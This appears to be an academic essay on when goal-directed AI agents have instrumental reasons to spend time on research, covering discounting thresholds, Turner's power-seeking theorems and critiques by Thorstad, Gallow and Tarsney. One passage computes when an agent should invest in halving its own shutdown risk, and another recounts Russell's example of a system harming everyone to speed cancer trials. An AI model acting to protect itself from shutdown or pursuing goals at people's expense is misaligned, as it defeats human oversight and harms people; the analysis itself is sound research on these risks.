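Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being replaced in each period, and its successor carries on the same project for the same goal 95% of the time. The chance that the project is not carried on is then only 0.5% per period, and the improvement needed to justify research falls from a factor of 19.7 to 1.51. An agent with good records and a like-minded successor therefore has as much reason to invest in research as one that expects to last a long time. But if the successor would find the new method on its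 own within 20 periods, the agent's research brings the benefit forward by at most 20 periods, and the improvement would have to be more than sixfold.

Research may also aim to reduce the risk of shutdown. For an agent with a time preference of 0.999 and a 1% risk of shutdown per period, halving the risk lengthens the effective horizon from 91 periods to 167, which raises the value of everything the agent does by a factor of 1.83. If a ten-period project has an even chance of halving the risk, a factor of 1.23 is enough to justify it, so the agent should go ahead. An agent with the same risk but a time preference of 0.9 would gain a factor of only 1.04, and it would need 5.3 to justify the project. An impatient agent has little reason to protect its future because its time preference already gives the future little weight.

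### Four conditions and how they fail

Adding a chance of disaster to the deadline case brings together the conditions that favour research. If the project ruins the agent with probability r, so that it produces nothing afterwards, the research is worthwhile when

(N−L) × (p(h−1) − r) > L.

The agent therefore needs a long horizon (N), a real chance that the result will change what it does (p), room for improvement (h), and tests that are short and safe (L and r).

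A long horizon can shorten for reasons unrelated to the agent's patience. A task may end, a competitor may publish the result, or the agent may expect other agents to do the research. In the last case, each agent may wait for another to do the research, so that none does it.

Uncertainty favours research only if some possible answer would change the agent's choice. Suppose the present method yields 1, and an alternative yields 0.9 on average. If the alternative is equally likely to yield 0.85 or 0.95, research into it is worthless, because the agent would keep the present method either way. If it is equally likely to yield 0.4 or 1.4, finding out which raises the agent's expected payoff from 1 to 1.2. The agent also has to recognise its uncertainty, and an agent with a dogmatic prior against untried methods does not.

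Even a patient agent should refuse research that carries too high a risk of ruin. If a test has a 10% chance of doubling the yield, an agent with 1,000 periods left should accept a risk of ruin of up to 9.0%. More periods raise this limit towards 10% but never past it, because a longer future raises the loss from ruin as much as the gain from success. If success would raise the yield by only 10%, the limit is 1%. Traps therefore make a patient agent cautious about dangerous tests, even though it is willing to run slow ones.

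The risk r covers only what the agent's own goal counts as a loss. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives tumours to everyone alive so it can run enough trials. These trials are fast, and r is low because the system's goal does not count the harm to people as a loss.

### How much research, not only whether

All the agents described so far, except the few whose goals conflict with it, would accept a better method if they had to give up nothing for it, but they differ in how much they would give up. Suppose an agent divides N periods between research and production, and each period of research raises its yield by 1% of the original level. After x periods of research, its total output is (N−x) × (1 + 0.01x), which is highest at x = (N−100)/2, or at zero if N is 100 or less. Alternatively, research may have diminishing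 returns, so that x periods raise the yield by 10% × √x. In both versions, 100 periods of research double the yield.

| Periods N | Best amount of research, steady returns | Best amount, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 450 | 232 |
| 10,000 | 4,950 | 2,970 |

With the same goal of maximum output and the same opportunities per period, an agent should spend anywhere from none to almost half of its time on research. Because knowledge is a convergent instrumental goal, an observer can expect the agent to value it. To predict how much research the agent will do, the observer also has to know the horizon and the returns to research. The two columns show that the returns matter even when the horizon is known.

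### Turner's results and the discount rate

Turner and colleagues developed a formal theory to study whether agents would seek power. Their agents move between a finite number of states, collect a reward in each, and act optimally. They asked which actions are optimal for most goals, meaning most ways of assigning rewards to states. They measured a state's power as, roughly, the reward per period that an agent starting there could get, averaged over many possible goals.

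In one of their examples, learning about an environment adds to this power. An agent can end up in any of five final states, but two of them each require finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. If the rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random gets 1/2 on average. Once it can reach the three easy states at will, it gets the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4. If it also knows the two hidden actions, it gets the best of five, which averages 5/6. These figures leave out the time spent learning because the agent cares only about its long-run average reward.

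Whether that omission matters depends on the discount rate. Suppose an agent can stop now in one final state, or travel for L periods and then choose among three other final states. Rewards in all states are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the agent earns rewards on the way, the probability that travelling is the better plan is 1/2 + γ^L/4, where γ is the discount factor per period. If it earns nothing on the way, as in research that stops production, the probability is 3/4 × γ^L.

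| γ | One period on the way, paid | Ten periods, paid | Ten periods, unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 59% | 26% |
| 0.99 | 75% | 73% | 68% |
| 0.999 | 75% | 75% | 74% |

At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward, so the number of later options doesn't matter, as Turner and colleagues note for their main example. With unrewarded travel and γ = 0.9, most random goals favour stopping now. The result depends on the length of the journey relative to the effective horizon, so a rewarded journey of 100 periods at γ = 0.99 gives 59%, the same as one of ten periods at γ = 0.9.

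Some theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* hold for every discount rate, but they require that the larger set of options contain an exact copy of the smaller one, including its timing. The paper describes this condition as hard to satisfy. The theorem that covers more realistic environments applies only to agents that maximise average reward, the limiting case γ = 1. A finite delay does not lower average reward, so this theorem leaves out the loss from delaying reward to do research.

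An action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so at every discount factor close enough to 1. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) shows how incentives carry over from one discount rate to another and extends the theory to many decision procedures that are not optimal. But the action that leads to more power is not always optimal for most goals. In another example from the 2019 paper, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of goals, because for most goals the more powerful state is a detour. Based on its theorems, the paper conjectures that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources, but it does not prove this.

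### Objections

Real research breaks the conditions of the Gittins index theorem because projects inform one another, tests can do permanent damage, and new options keep appearing. The thresholds in this section do not depend on the theorem. They compare two complete plans, researching and then using the better method or doing no research, and this comparison does not require the arms to be independent. When several projects share their results, the comparison has to include all of them, which usually raises the value of the research. The conditions matter more when choosing among many uncertain projects, because an index calculated for each project alone can rank basic research far too low.

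A second objection is that training may not give an AI system a fixed discount factor, or any discount factor at all. The language models that researchers have tested explored too little even when information was free, which no discount factor explains. A system could also discount inconsistently over time, like a hyperbolic discounter who keeps postponing an experiment they plan to run. If training rewards a system only for finishing tasks of about 100 steps, the system may act as though nothing after the task counted. A ten-step project with a one-in-ten chance of success would then be worthwhile only if success more than doubled the system's output.

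Training can also lead to too much research. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and, when keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. An agent that developers reward for informative experiments might likewise come to run experiments for their own sake. It would then sacrifice more for information than the index justifies, and a calculation based on its supposed final goal would underestimate how much research it does. The formulas describe what an agent should do given its goal and how it weights time. Predicting a trained system's behaviour requires measuring both, for example by varying the time left in a task and observing how much the system gives up to run a test.

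In work published in 2024, Dmitri Gallow questions whether arguments about convergence predict much. He accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, he points out that if power means being able to pursue one's ends without costs, then power is useful by definition and the claim becomes uninteresting. According to Thorstad's summary, Gallow also finds that agents may tend to keep their options open, but that nobody can derive a troubling kind of power-seeking without stronger assumptions about what the agents want.

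Good's theorem is open to a similar complaint, since an agent that is free to ignore information obviously can't lose by receiving it. When getting the information takes time away from production, the claim is no longer trivial and can be false. An agent with 100 periods left should refuse a one-in-ten chance of doubling its output if the attempt takes ten periods. For research, the stronger assumptions Gallow asks for are mostly facts about the task, such as its length, the chance of success and the size of the possible gain. An observer can often estimate these without knowing the agent's deepest values.

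Thorstad separates three claims that earlier arguments conflated: that something would help an agent achieve its goal, that the agent will pursue it, and that the agent will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent might find research useful but be unwilling to experiment on people. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A model's answer in conversation is weak evidence about what an agent would do in pursuit of a goal, but it does show that a system can consider more than the literal wording of a task.

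Thorstad's other objection concerns counting goals. Turner and colleagues obtain their results by swapping rewards between states and checking what most of the resulting goals favour. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the goal it has, and that well-chosen training can make most of the swapped goals very unlikely. The count also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep. If carrying on led to a choice among three states, a patient agent with random rewards would carry on 75% of the time when there was one way to stop, but only 23% of the time when stopping led to a choice among ten Dreamland states, even though nothing important about stopping had changed.

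The objection weakens any argument that research must be attractive because it opens many possibilities, since one can count the same possible discoveries as three or as three hundred. The objection is weaker against the argument that research may produce a better method. If an agent's goal requires a large amount of some output, a method that doubles the yield serves that goal regardless of how one counts the possible results, and the only question is whether the doubling is worth the time the research takes.

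A counting argument can also support a firm prediction about an agent's first step, even when there is no reason to expect it to want one result over another. Suppose an agent is equally likely to want any of 100 final results, and 97 of them require better technology. There is then a 97% chance that its best plan begins with improving its technology. To rely on this prediction, an observer would have to check that most of the results the agent might want are out of reach today and that reaching them is worth the delay.

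Tarsney expects the argument for power-seeking to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute control over outcomes, because such control is attractive for almost any goal. He expects it to be less predictive in a world of many competing agents, where pursuing power is risky and closes off other options. An agent can often learn something without taking anything from anyone else, so a small agent among many may have good reason to run an experiment that uses few resources even where a bid for power would be foolish. Whether it would also run a long or dangerous experiment depends on its time horizon and on how much its methods could still improve.
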